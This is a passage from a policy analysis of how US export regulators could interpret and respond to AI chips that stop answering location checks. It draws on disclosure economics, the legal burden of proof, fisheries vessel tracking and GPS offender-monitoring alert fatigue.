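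Lawful chips that can't reply are like the uninformed managers. Kartik and colleagues show that, if senders don't change their behavior, silence looks worse the more likely a sender is to have evidence. For chips, let p be the chance that a lawful chip can reply by the deadline, and let b be the base rate. If diverted chips never reply, then

chance of diversion given silence = b / (b + (1 − b) × (1 − p))

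| Lawful chips able to reply | Chance of diversion, 1% base rate | Chance of diversion, 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 98% | 34% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A silent chip is more likely to have been diverted than to be lawful once lawful failures are rarer than diversions. Spare landmark addresses and warnings before certificates expire reduce false alarms, and they also raise the probability that a remaining silent chip was diverted, because fewer lawful chips are silent. The 100% row shows Grossman's and Milgrom's result, which no real data center will reach.

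Unlike a manager, who decides whether to speak, a data-center owner may not know that a chip has stopped reporting. BIS can call the owner, and the response may be informative. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if a chip starts replying an hour after BIS calls, the owner could probably have made it reply earlier. But an innocent owner who had just learned that a firewall was blocking the chip's replies would fix it just as quickly. BIS would need to find out, for example from the site's monitoring records, whether the owner already knew about the silence.

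BIS could also ask the exporter and the chipmaker for evidence, which could make the owner more or less forthcoming. In Kartik and colleagues' model, another source of evidence makes each party more willing to disclose if staying silent brings a penalty. (They mention a $70 million fine Honda received for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.) If disclosure is burdensome, another source makes each party less willing, because a lawful owner can expect the other source to correct some of the bad impression that silence leaves. A penalty for unexplained silence would therefore work well with requests to other companies, while a burdensome reporting process could lead owners to leave the explanation to the exporter.

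### Isolated and secret facilities

Some lawful owners will refuse to reply to a location check because of the security risk. A defense laboratory may run its chips on a network with no outside connection, and would have to open one to reply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could obtain location data from chips in sensitive government and military systems.

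Tao Burga, an Institute for Progress fellow, told AI Frontiers that a timing check wouldn't reveal what a chip is doing, or even exactly where it is. That is a good answer to ordinary commercial privacy worries, but it doesn't help a laboratory whose rules forbid any outside connection.

At an isolated site, lawful and diverted chips are equally likely to be silent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral because it leaves beliefs unchanged, whatever they were before. Brass and Aarne's suspicion of silent chips therefore makes sense for connected sites but not for isolated ones, and BIS needs to know which kind of site it is dealing with.

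Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give another reason to find out early. They study senders who know their own disclosure costs when the audience doesn't. When these costs are generally low, greater uncertainty about them makes senders less likely to disclose. If BIS can't tell which owners have a good reason not to reply, owners with weak reasons can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

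The CAIS Action Fund proposes using the on-site audits that the Chip Security Act would permit. An owner would register the site as isolated, and BIS would then rely on the audits and ignore the silence. This is sensible, but a smuggler would also want to register, because registration excuses silence indefinitely. Before the chips arrive, an inspector should confirm that the site exists and has enough power and space for them. BIS has much less reason to believe an owner who mentions a secret network only after the chips have gone silent.

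### What different silences suggest

At first, silence from a chip that has never reported is weak evidence of diversion, because there is no record of normal behavior to compare it with. Suppose that 30 days after export, 60% of lawful chips and 95% of diverted ones have yet to reply, because many lawful chips are still in crates. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If after six months only 2% of lawful chips have yet to reply, and the diverted share is still 95%, the ratio rises to about 48. The base rate of diversion is probably also higher for these chips, because known smugglers have often diverted servers before anyone installed them. BIS should therefore ask for evidence when an owner keeps postponing the date for a first reply.

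A chip that stops reporting must once have worked and reached a landmark server, so its owner can't claim that the site was always isolated. If seven of the eight chips in a server still respond from the right place, the eighth has probably failed, since a smuggler would normally take the whole server. If all eight stop, the host computer may have frozen or someone may have taken the server away. Silence that begins just after the owner loses its lease or is sold is more worrying than silence that follows a week of logged memory errors.

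Some suspicion should remain when a chip returns after a gap, because diverted chips are more likely to have such gaps. In the 30-day example, 1.7% of lawful chips and 5% of diverted ones miss the first day but reply later in the month. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, so at a 1% base rate the chance of diversion falls from 31% on the first day to about 3% once the chip replies.

That calculation counts any valid reply, but some replies are much more reassuring than others. A reply fast enough to exclude every prohibited country shows that the chip is in a permitted place now, unless the owner is using a private line. It doesn't show where the chip was during the gap, who is using it now, or whether other chips that went silent at the same time have been diverted. If the chip used to answer in 2 ms and now takes 20 ms, the gap and the longer delay are consistent with a move abroad,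 but also with a change of internet provider. The registry should therefore keep a record of the gap after the chip starts replying again, so that investigators can see whether the same owner's chips keep going silent.

When a whole site goes silent, the chips' likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the chips went silent independently. One chip's silence for a day has a likelihood ratio of 45, so two independent silences would have a ratio of 2,025. At a base rate of 1%, that would put the chance of diversion at 95%. But if the chips all depend on the same network switch, each silence after the first adds almost no evidence, even if 10,000 chips are silent.

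What the silent chips have in common can suggest why they went silent. Brass and Aarne expect regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips, such as those with the same buyer or shipping company, over monitoring individual ones. If chips belonging to several unrelated owners go silent in one building, the likely cause is a power or network failure. Fraud is a more plausible explanation when chips go silent in five buildings whose only connection is a reseller, though the reseller may have installed the same faulty firmware in all the chips.

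A whole site also goes silent when a smuggler empties a data hall, so BIS should still ask for an explanation. If the explanation is a blackout, BIS can check with the power company and test whether other equipment in the building still responds.

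## When the law treats silence as a violation

BIS can ask an owner why a chip has gone silent, but the owner can ignore the question unless a law gives it some force. Lawmakers have four main options. They can make a company report the silence, make the owner explain it, presume diversion until the owner disproves it, or penalize the silence itself.

### Who must prove what

Suppose eight chips at a data center near Kuala Lumpur stop replying. The table shows what each side would have to prove.

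| Legal response | What BIS must prove in a civil case | How the owner avoids liability | What prosecutors must prove in a criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The check failed, the deadline passed, and the responsible company filed nothing | Files on time, even without knowing the cause | The company willfully failed to file |
| Duty to explain | BIS asked, and the answer was late, missing or false | Gives a truthful answer with the required records | The owner willfully withheld or falsified the answer |
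| Presumption of diversion | The chips stayed silent past the deadline | Produces evidence that the chips are where they should be | The diversion itself, and willfulness |
| Penalty for silence | The chips stayed silent past the deadline | Fits an exception written into the rule, such as a power cut | The owner silenced the chips on purpose, knowing that this was illegal |

In a civil export case, BIS must show that a violation is more likely than not, and it generally doesn't have to show that the company knew it was breaking a rule. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, and can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can act alone to impose civil penalties on a foreign firm, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, while a criminal case against someone abroad requires the Justice Department to indict them and get them extradited.

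A presumption can be weak or strong. A weak presumption, the kind used in most federal civil trials, only requires the other side to produce some evidence. If the Kuala Lumpur owner produced a repair company's receipt for the eight chips, the presumption would no longer apply and BIS would have to prove diversion. Under a strong presumption, the owner would have to persuade the judge that the receipt was genuine, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

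Prosecutors can't use the strong form, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not make a defendant disprove part of the crime. A jury may still draw an inference from silence, but only a reasonable one. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Court rejected a drug law's rule that jurors could infer from possession of marijuana that the defendant knew it had been smuggled into the country. Nobody had shown that people who possessed marijuana were more likely than not to know this. With the invented figures from the earlier illustration, a month of silence would pass that test if smugglers had diverted one chip in 100, but not if they had diverted one in 1,000.

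A penalty for silence is the easiest of the four to enforce because regulators don't have to prove that a chip was diverted. But it would fall mostly on the wrong people, because regulators can fine a working data center for a badly configured firewall but can't collect from a shell company that has already dissolved.

### The failed-confirmation clause

Huizenga's June 28 amendment to the defense bill takes the first option. Under it, the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a requirement that companies tell BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". Companies would first get reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The amendment contains no presumption of diversion and no separate penalty for silence. But breaking any rule made under it would count as a violation of the Export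 Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law. A company that never filed a required report could therefore face the same maximum penalties as a smuggler.

Congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill by December 5, 2026, so it was too early to tell whether the clause had survived. Faisal's summary of the deal mentions location tracking and inventory monitoring but not the reporting of failed checks.

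The wording has already softened once. In the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" the reporting requirement. Under the June wording, Commerce could leave the requirement out, and BIS might then never learn of failed checks.

The original bill required a report only when there was credible evidence of diversion. The June text uses the phrase "fail to confirm", so a lack of proof that a chip has not been diverted is enough. That covers every silent chip, whatever the reason, and every unconfirmed result, such as the slow reply from a Tokyo chip whose traffic takes an indirect route. It also covers an audit that comes up one chip short because a technician wrote down the wrong serial number.

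The phrase leaves out some suspicious cases. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or another country that Commerce names. If a chip registered in Frankfurt replies within milliseconds to a server in Singapore, the reply seriously contradicts the registration but also confirms that the chip is not in China. Read literally, the clause would not require a report. It also would not require one when a prohibited user gains access to a chip that stays in place. The amendment elsewhere requires Commerce to study ways of detecting chips that have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the reporting clause covers only diversion. Commerce would need to use its other powers to collect reports of both kinds of case.

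Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, according to Faisal. A timing check on one of these licensed chips can show that it is in China, which is lawful, but not whether the approved buyer still has it. Even if the check worked perfectly, Commerce would have to rely on audits or company statements to find that out.

Failed confirmations also include cases with evidence of tampering, which the amendment defines to include efforts to "disable" a mechanism. An owner who turns off a helper processor to stop servers crashing may also disable the location check. The word "efforts" suggests that Congress means deliberate evasion, but the final rule should make this explicit. Otherwise, careful operators will file tampering reports about ordinary maintenance.

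The amendment gives companies a reasonable time to fix the mechanism, but doesn't mention time to find the chip. The number of reports depends mostly on how long Commerce considers reasonable. In the illustrative fleet of 3 million lawful chips, the invented figures are 2% silent after one day and 0.3% after 30 days. With those figures, a one-day limit would make 60,000 chips reportable at any given time, and a 30-day limit would make 9,000 reportable.

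The amendment also leaves open which companies must report, although it exempts firms that only manufacture chips for others. It requires Commerce to seek public comment on who should have the duty. It doesn't settle whether a failed network switch that takes 500 chips offline requires one report or 500. The maximum civil penalty under the 2018 law is $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If each unreported chip were a separate violation, forgetting to report a 500-chip outage could in theory cost $150 million. BIS would be unlikely to seek anything close to that, but a cautious company might report every outage immediately, and the repair period would then do little to reduce the number of reports.

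### What "knowledge" means in export law

Existing rules cover companies that choose not to find out about diversion. Once a distributor or reseller resells a chip, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens to it unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning them.

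Under BIS's guidance, a warning sign, or "red flag", in a transaction gives the exporter a duty to inquire before going ahead. Exporters also must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

Location checks would give companies more red flags. The regulations don't define "high probability" as a percentage, and one silent chip would rarely meet that standard. But suppose a reseller has bought 2,000 chips, 1,500 have never replied, and the reseller now orders 2,000 more. An exporter that fills the order without asking about the first batch would have trouble claiming ignorance.

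Nvidia may be in this position before Congress requires anything. Once non-US neoclouds have to use Fleet Intelligence, the company should be able to see which of their chips have stopped reporting. It can also act on that information more easily than a government can, because it doesn't have to prove diversion before declining to sell a customer more chips.

### Refused visits and the Unverified List

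BIS has more experience with another kind of missing information, an end-use check that it can't complete. When it can't confirm that a foreign company is a legitimate recipient of US goods, it puts the company on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions to supply the company. For goods that need no license, they must first get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. BIS doesn't have to prove that the company diverted anything, and it takes the company off the list once it can verify it.

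The Entity List is harsher. Exporters need a license to send a listed company anything its entry covers, which is often everything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS usually denies the license. BIS can list a company that obstructs a check by keeping officials out or giving them false information.

In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for cases where a foreign government, rather than the company, prevents a check. If the government prevents the check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still hasn't allowed the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. BIS moved nine Russian companies this way that December.

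A refused visit is stronger evidence than a lost signal because a hardware fault can silence a chip without its owner noticing, while an owner who turns inspectors away after weeks of notice has decided to do so. An honest company can also let inspectors in fairly easily, but a company whose servers are in Shenzhen has nothing to show them unless it builds replicas, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

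A refusal is much weaker evidence when it comes from a government. Officials in Beijing may block a visit for diplomatic reasons, whatever the company has done or wants. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China allowed checks. Those companies had been on the list for months, and BIS was satisfied with them once it could visit. So the 60-day policy makes more sense as a way to limit risk and put pressure on governments than as a judgment about particular companies.

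BIS could respond to a chip's silence by requesting a visit, and impose legal consequences only for a refusal. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for randomly recalling chips works similarly. An owner who misses the deadline for sending in a chip faces further investigation or an on-site inspection, rather than an automatic finding of guilt.

### Ships that stop transmitting

Fisheries regulators have dealt with silent trackers for decades. Many countries require larger fishing boats to carry a satellite device that reports their position to the authorities. Under the European Union's detailed rules of 2011, since revised, a captain whose device failed had to report the boat's position by other means every four hours. If the authorities received no data for 12 hours, they had to notify the captain. If this happened more than three times in a year, they had to have the device checked and investigate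 possible tampering. After a failure, a boat in port could not leave until the device worked, unless it had permission to go and have the device repaired or replaced.

When a boat goes silent, these rules give the captain another way to show where it is and require repairs before its next trip, rather than presuming that it is fishing illegally. A data center could likewise send its monitoring logs, or show the chips on a live video call, while it repaired the connection. Chips have no exact equivalent of a boat's return to port, because an installed chip can keep working indefinitely. The closest is the owner's next purchase, which BIS or the supplier could delay until the old chips respond or the owner accounts for them.

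US sanctions officials deal with a different device, the automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts a ship's identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions. In a 2020 advisory to the shipping industry, the State Department, the Treasury and the Coast Guard list disabled transponders among the common signs of sanctions evasion, but acknowledge that captains sometimes have good reasons to switch them off, such as avoiding pirates. The agencies encourage companies to check a ship's transmission history and to write contracts that let them drop customers who repeatedly switch off AIS. The advisory treats a gap in transmission as a reason to investigate, much like a red flag in export law.

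Investigators still have to tell a switched-off transponder from one whose signals satellites failed to pick up. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, did this for fishing boats worldwide, using data from 2017 to 2019. They counted a gap as suspected disabling only if it lasted at least 12 hours and began at least 50 nautical miles from shore, which leaves out boats that switch off near port. They also required good satellite reception in the area and regular signals from the boat before the gap. More than 55,000 gaps met these conditions. They hid over 4.9 million hours of activity, an average of nearly four days per gap and up to 6% of the boats' total.

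The same approach would work for chips. BIS might even find it easier, because other chips on the same switch show whether the network was working when one went silent.

Even deliberate disabling doesn't prove a violation. Welch and colleagues found more of it near the boundaries of national waters and in places where boats transfer their catch to other ships, which fits illegal fishing. But they also linked it to captains hiding from pirates and competitors. A data-center owner might similarly block location checks to hide how much spare capacity it has. A penalty for silence could reasonably cover that owner, but a presumption that it had diverted the chips would be wrong.

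### For and against a presumption

The best argument for presuming diversion is that the owner has the evidence. Repair tickets, shipping papers and power records belong to the data center or its contractors, and BIS may have no practical way to get them. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that US officials can trace chips that pass through a foreign company without formal cooperation from its government, because the officials would need the company's records and perhaps inspections abroad. An honest owner can often settle the matter in an afternoon by switching the chip on.

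A presumption also makes silence less useful to a smuggler. A reseller who has sent 200 chips to Shenzhen could otherwise disconnect them, report a fault and wait, knowing that BIS has to prove where they went. The presumption gives unexplained silence the same civil consequences as a proven diversion, so the reseller gains nothing by disconnecting the chips.

But some innocent owners would lose. The owner of a scrapped chip may have nothing but a recycler's receipt, and a company that bought servers secondhand may have no records from before the sale. In the illustration, all 9,000 lawful chips still silent after 30 days would be under suspicion. Their owners could explain most of them, but how convincing they are would depend heavily on their paperwork, and a professional smuggler with forged receipts might do better than an honest small firm with a spreadsheet.

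Foreign secrecy laws could prevent even a willing owner from answering. France, for example, prohibits handing over commercial documents for use in foreign legal proceedings except through official channels. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), in which a Swiss company sued to recover property the US government had seized during the Second World War. Swiss authorities had forbidden the company to hand over bank records. The Court held that a judge could not dismiss the case over the missing records, since the company had tried in good faith to produce them, but also said that the judge might be justified in drawing unfavorable inferences on particular points. The same compromise would suit chips. An owner whom local law prevents from answering would not be automatically liable but would have to offer other proof, such as an inspection by its own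 government. The June amendment leaves room for this because it directs Commerce to be flexible where data laws require it.

An owner would also find it hard to challenge a badly designed presumption in court. The amendment applies the 2018 law's procedural provisions to chip rules, and those provisions exempt most export control decisions from the statute under which US courts normally review agency action. An owner could still bring a constitutional challenge.

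The effect on sales is harder to predict. A buyer choosing between Nvidia and a Chinese supplier might dislike the risk of being presumed a smuggler because of a network fault. The amendment reflects concern about competition, since it would require Commerce to assess foreign chips every year. But a burden on US competitiveness would not be enough for a waiver. Commerce would also have to find that the mechanisms are inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers haven't dealt adequately with foreign chips outside the rules, and then give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would therefore come too late if the rule was annoying customers from the first month. The amendment would also have Commerce consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries, which would give owners a reason to keep their chips reporting without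 any threat.

On balance, a presumption of violation is justified only in civil cases and licensing decisions, and only after the owner has ignored a specific question or refused a visit. By then BIS has more evidence than the chip's silence. A presumption that took effect as soon as a chip missed a deadline would save BIS some work but burden many lawful owners.

### Graduated deadlines

The systems above allow very different amounts of time.

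| System | First deadline | What follows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fishing rules of 2011 | 12 hours without data | Authorities notify the captain | Device check and tampering investigation after more than three such gaps in a year |
| Random chip recall (proposed) | 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip | Investigation or inspection | None specified |
| BIS policy of October 2022 | 60 days without a check | Process for the Unverified List | Process for the Entity List after another 60 days |
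| June 2026 amendment | "Reasonable time", not yet set | Report to BIS, if Commerce requires one | None specified |

A fishing boat can enter closed waters within hours, so fisheries authorities need to act quickly. BIS gains less from speed because it can't stop a truck in Malaysia, and a chip may already be in China by the time it misses its deadline. But BIS can still stop the next shipment to the same buyer, which is a reason to pause new sales early and leave accusations until much later.

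One possible schedule, with invented periods, would start with an automatic message to the owner after two days of silence. After 14 days, the company would report each incident to BIS separately. After 30 days, the owner would have to explain the silence and provide records, and the supplier would hold further deliveries in the meantime. If the explanation was missing or unconvincing, BIS would ask for a live video inspection or a visit by day 60. If the owner refused, BIS could consider listing the company for obstruction. If a government blocked the inspection or visit, the 60-day policy would apply.

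The periods should vary with the risk, as the amendment already allows the mechanisms to do. A large cloud company with years of good records could have longer to explain a silent chip, while a new reseller whose chips had never reported might have to explain after a week. Commerce should also limit extensions, because otherwise a smuggler could put off the visit indefinitely by reporting a new fault every month.

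## Alert overload in GPS monitoring of offenders

A schedule of deadlines works only if somebody reads the alerts and can still tell which ones matter. Courts and parole offices have had trouble picking out the important alerts since ankle monitors came into use in 1983. Their officers receive location alerts about thousands of people, and most of the alerts are harmless. Unlike chip tracking, these programs have published alert counts, and official reviews have examined what happened when officers missed an important alert.

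### What triggers an alert

Radio-frequency monitors check whether a person is at home. A transmitter on the ankle signals to a unit in the house, which raises an alert if the signal stops during a curfew. GPS monitors track the wearer away from home as well. The device calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it over the cellular network to a monitoring center, where software compares it with the wearer's schedule and a map of permitted and forbidden zones. The U.S. Courts warn that combining satellite and cellular technology compounds the weaknesses of both, and that harmless alerts are common.

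*AP Impact*, an Associated Press investigation (Caruso and Riccardi, 2013), reports that most straps on GPS bracelets are easy to cut, partly because a bracelet could interfere with medical equipment. The device relies on an alert sent when someone stretches or cuts the strap.

| Trigger | Common harmless cause | Nearest equivalent for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a permitted zone or entering a forbidden one | Late bus, position error | Reply that contradicts the registry |
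| Stretched or cut strap | Accidental damage, faulty sensor | Disabled location software |
| Low battery | Wearer forgot to charge it | Power failure |
| Lost satellite signal | Large building | Unconfirmed result |
| Lost cellular signal | Poor coverage | Silent chip |

### How many alerts each person produces

Caruso and Riccardi asked a sample of US agencies for their alarm counts. The 21 that answered logged 256,408 alarms for 26,343 people in April 2013, or about 10 per person. Delaware's 31 field officers handled 514 alarms a day, about 17 per officer. A Tennessee audit of 68 people on GPS found 11,347 alerts over 10 months.

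The Durango Herald reported that Colorado's parole division received 89,000 alerts in six months, and CBS News reported that there were 1,500 bracelets. *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 1.1 million alerts over five years for people awaiting federal trial.

The most recent figures come from England and Wales. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) cites a government-commissioned review that estimated between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. Such a wide range suggests that alerts are poorly counted.

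| Program | Alerts | People | Alerts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | 256,408 | 26,343 | 10 a month |
| Tennessee sample, 10 months | 11,347 | 68 | 17 a month |
| Colorado parole, six months to April 2013 | 89,000 | About 1,500 | 10 a month |
| US federal pretrial, 2018–2022 | 1.1 million | 43,989 | 25 in total |
| England and Wales, one year | 530,000 to 3 million | 28,700 | 1.5 to 9 a month |

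The federal figure is lower partly because it covers each person's whole time on the monitor within those five years, however short. About 900 of those people, or 2%, ever absconded from the program, which gives an idea of the base rate. The 1.1 million alerts included many lesser violations, but an officer opening an alert had little reason to expect that the person had absconded.

Lost signals cause a large share of the alerts. Armstrong and Freeman (2011), in *Examining GPS monitoring alerts triggered by sex offenders*, analyzed two years of official alert data from Maricopa County, Arizona, starting when state law made GPS monitoring mandatory for certain people convicted of sex offenses. Loss of satellite signal caused many equipment alerts and added considerably to officers' work. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, summarizing the study, says it followed 154 people and found that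 faulty alerts took up a disproportionate amount of officers' time. True violations were more likely to involve tampering. An earlier Arizona legislative study, reported by Government Technology, found more than 35,000 false alerts from 140 people, about 250 each.

Wisconsin's monitoring center lost cellular contact with 895 people a total of 56,853 times, or about 64 times each, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism. Lost satellite signals generated another 32,766 alerts, half of them serious enough to investigate.

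The devices usually work. GAO reports that when federal officers return equipment that seems broken, the contractor usually finds it fully functional and traces the problem to poor environmental conditions or faulty installation. In the British review, software errors caused only 3% to 10% of alerts, but software errors are a much narrower category than all lost signals and flat batteries.

No program in the table publishes the share of alerts that lead to a confirmed violation, but the British figures allow a rough estimate. Staff must review every alert, and between 10% and 50% of alerts lead to a "breach pack", a file of evidence for the police or probation service. Only 20% to 27% of those packs have a recorded outcome, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". Multiplying the shares, with about half of the recorded outcomes leading to action, gives

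lowest: 10% × 20% × 50% = 1%

highest: 50% × 27% × 50% ≈ 7%

So officials are known to have acted on between 1% and 7% of alerts. If the packs without a recorded outcome led to action as often as those with one, the range would be 5% to 25%. Neither range measures precision in the strict sense, because officers may take no action over a real but trivial breach, such as arriving home 10 minutes late.

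### David Renz

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alerts after many have proved harmless. Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, had both alert fatigue and a rule meant to reduce the number of alerts. They were tired of alarms caused by problems such as lost satellite signals, so they asked their monitoring company to contact them only if an alert lasted more than five minutes.

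They were supervising David Renz while he awaited trial on child-pornography charges. They missed 46 alerts from his bracelet in nine weeks, including the one it sent when he took it off in March 2013. He then raped a 10-year-old girl and killed her mother, and later pleaded guilty.

The five-minute rule was only part of the failure. Caruso and Riccardi quote an official review that found Renz's monitor had sent multiple tamper alerts over several weeks. Officers neither inspected the equipment nor recorded the alerts in his file. Usually they did nothing, and at most they told him to "stop messing with the transmitter". A 2010 audit had already found lapses at the same office, including missed visits to people on monitors. After the murder, the federal courts reorganized the monitoring unit, retrained its staff, and dismissed or demoted some of them.

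A simple count of alerts might not have singled Renz out. His 46 alerts in nine weeks came to about 22 a month, only twice the average in the Associated Press sample. Repeated tamper alerts were far more unusual. By the higher of two published counts, Colorado's bracelets averaged about one tamper warning every two months. The Syracuse rule sorted alerts by duration. That makes sense for lost signals but not for strap alerts, because a person can take a bracelet off in seconds.

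### Evan Ebel

Evan Ebel, a Colorado parolee, had given his officers little trouble. He called in every day and once phoned because nobody had asked for his weekly drug test. At 1:54 p.m. on March 14, 2013, his bracelet sent a tamper alert. The contractor told the Department of Corrections right away, according to The Gazette's *DOC changes parole policy in wake of Clements killing*.

Accounts differ on what the department did next. One CBS News report says officials left Ebel a message that night, telling him to come in two days later to have the bracelet repaired. The Gazette says an officer did not try to call him until March 16, and a second CBS News report also dates the call to two days after the alert. Ebel did not come in. On March 17 someone shot and killed Nathan Leon, a pizza delivery driver. On March 18 Ebel's father told officers he feared his son had fled. On March 19 a gunman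 killed Tom Clements, the head of the Department of Corrections, at his front door. Investigators suspected Ebel of both killings. He died in a shootout with Texas authorities before Colorado issued a warrant for his arrest.

Renz's officers had grown used to his alerts, while Ebel had behaved well on parole and his kind of alert often meant a fault. The parole director told KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, that because of Ebel's record, officers had expected him to call them about the alert. That was a reasonable guess about the average compliant parolee, but officers could have tested it with little effort by phoning him the same afternoon and visiting if he didn't answer.

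The frequency of tamper alerts is less clear. The Durango Herald reported about 600 in six months, or 100 a month, while CBS News reported 817 a month. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a tamper alert. Even at 817 a month, the state's 212 parole officers would have averaged about four each, compared with about 70 alerts of all kinds.

In April 2013 Colorado began requiring officers to respond to tamper alerts within two hours, according to the Associated Press article *Colo. officials order faster responses to parolees*. A spokeswoman told The Durango Herald that the department could not respond that quickly to every alert.

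### Waiting periods, calls and separate queues

Most agencies do not send an officer to every alert. Some filter alerts by duration. In Syracuse, an alert that ended within five minutes was in effect cleared automatically. There can be a delay even without such a rule. GAO notes that officers may be notified of a lost cellular connection only after a certain period. The federal system also lets districts choose a low-risk setting for people who pose no threat to the community, which gives officers longer to respond to six types of schedule-related alert, such as a late return home.

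Officers and operators resolve many of the remaining alerts by telephone. They can ask the wearer to recharge the device, or to stand by a window until it picks up a satellite signal. Caruso and Riccardi found that in most states officials rarely responded in person because a call could clear so many alerts. British officials are developing a prototype that would warn wearers of a breach almost immediately so that they can correct it themselves.

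In many places, a monitoring center handles alerts first. The federal call center resolves minor alerts and passes on "key" ones, such as tampering, for immediate investigation. Chief officers told GAO that the center reduced their staff's work outside normal hours, when 44% of alerts arrive. The size of the reduction is unknown because the federal case system did not record how long investigations took. Tennessee closed its round-the-clock screening center in 2011 to save money, while lawmakers more than doubled the number of people who had to wear GPS. A later audit found that officers had failed to clear or confirm 80% of the alerts in its sample. Because both changes happened together, the audit can't show how much of the backlog was due to the closure.

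*Monitoring High-Risk Sex Offenders With GPS Technology* (Gies, Gainey and colleagues, 2012) evaluated California's program and recommended a monitoring center to screen alerts. The National Institute of Justice reports that 89% of parole agents surveyed for the study said GPS took more time than traditional supervision. The program still seemed worthwhile, because the risk of a sex-related violation was nearly three times as high under ordinary parole as under GPS, according to GPS World's *GPS Monitoring of Sex Offenders Can Cut Recidivism*, and GPS cost only $8.51 more a day. A system with many false alarms can evidently still change behavior, perhaps because wearers don't know which alerts officers will ignore.

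A monitoring center's effectiveness depends on its staff and its reporting rules. In Florida, a company with one person on call for 81 people took six hours to tell anyone that a shooting suspect had removed his tracker. In Louisiana, a district attorney alleged that a man awaiting trial had broken his release conditions at least 967 times in about 10 weeks, according to News From The States. The private company paid to monitor him reported none of this, and later said he was not in violation because he had been in touch with its office.

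Separate queues let officers answer urgent alerts first, but other alerts can then go unnoticed. Orange County, Florida, received so many alerts that it stopped all immediate notifications except those for attempts to remove the bracelet. Under that rule, officers would have been notified of the alert that Syracuse missed. But Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial for a home invasion, broke his curfew 53 times in a month without a response. Prosecutors say that on one of those occasions he shot three people and killed a witness against him.

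On a visit to a British police force, the National Audit Office saw that staff often appeared to treat all alerts and breaches alike, whether the cause was a short technical fault or a long gap in the monitoring of a high-risk offender. For all but a small group of the most dangerous people, the contractor has 29 to 53 hours after a breach to send officials the details. In February 2026 it took 20 hours on average.

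Acting quickly on every alert would do harm too. Of 52 arrest warrants issued by Wisconsin's monitoring center, 13 were for people whose equipment had technical problems around the same time.

### What carries over to chips

BIS should expect its staff to discount frequent alerts. An investigator who has traced 50 silent chips to frozen host computers will assume the next one has the same cause, and will usually be right. But the investigator may also dismiss a more significant alert that looks the same, such as eight chips going silent the day after their owner loses its lease. Sorting alerts by cause and context would help more than asking staff to stay vigilant.

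A waiting period also reduces the work of monitoring chips, and the delay is less harmful than it is with offenders. Two days were far too long in Ebel's case, because a dangerous person can attack someone within hours. The harm from a diverted chip builds up over months of computing, so BIS can usually wait a few days before asking questions, and it doesn't need officers on call at night.

Automatic clearing is also safer for chips than for bracelets. Renewed contact after a tamper alert proves only that the bracelet works, since the wearer may have taken it off. A fast signed reply is much better evidence because it comes from the chip itself, though a slow one should not close the alert. The system should also count alerts that clear by themselves, because they can form a pattern that no single alert reveals, as Renz's short alerts did.

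Officers have to reach each wearer separately, whereas one call to a data center, backed by its records, may account for thousands of silent chips. Wearers also have no equivalent of the other chips in a server, which may help show why one has gone silent. Nobody else's ankle monitor could have shown whether Renz's strap was faulty.

Chips should also produce far fewer alerts per device, because they don't travel around with a person or run out of battery. The earlier illustration assumed 156,000 false alarms a year from 3 million chips, or about one for every 19 chips. Each British tag produces between 18 and 105 alerts of all kinds a year. But a chip program can't spend nearly as much on each device. Monitoring one person in England and Wales costs an average of £4,900 a year, and at that price monitoring 3 million chips would cost nearly £15 billion.

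The British tagging records also contained outdated entries. In March 2026 officials were reviewing about 8,900 people, 24% of those who were supposed to be on a tag, because the system listed an active order for them but no tag. Some should have been monitored but were not, while others had expired orders that nobody had closed. Officials closed many expired orders in June, including some for devices that had not communicated for more than 14 days, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026). A chip registry will accumulate similar entries for scrapped and resold hardware. BIS would need evidence before deleting them, because a long-silent chip with an outdated entry could equally have been smuggled to China.

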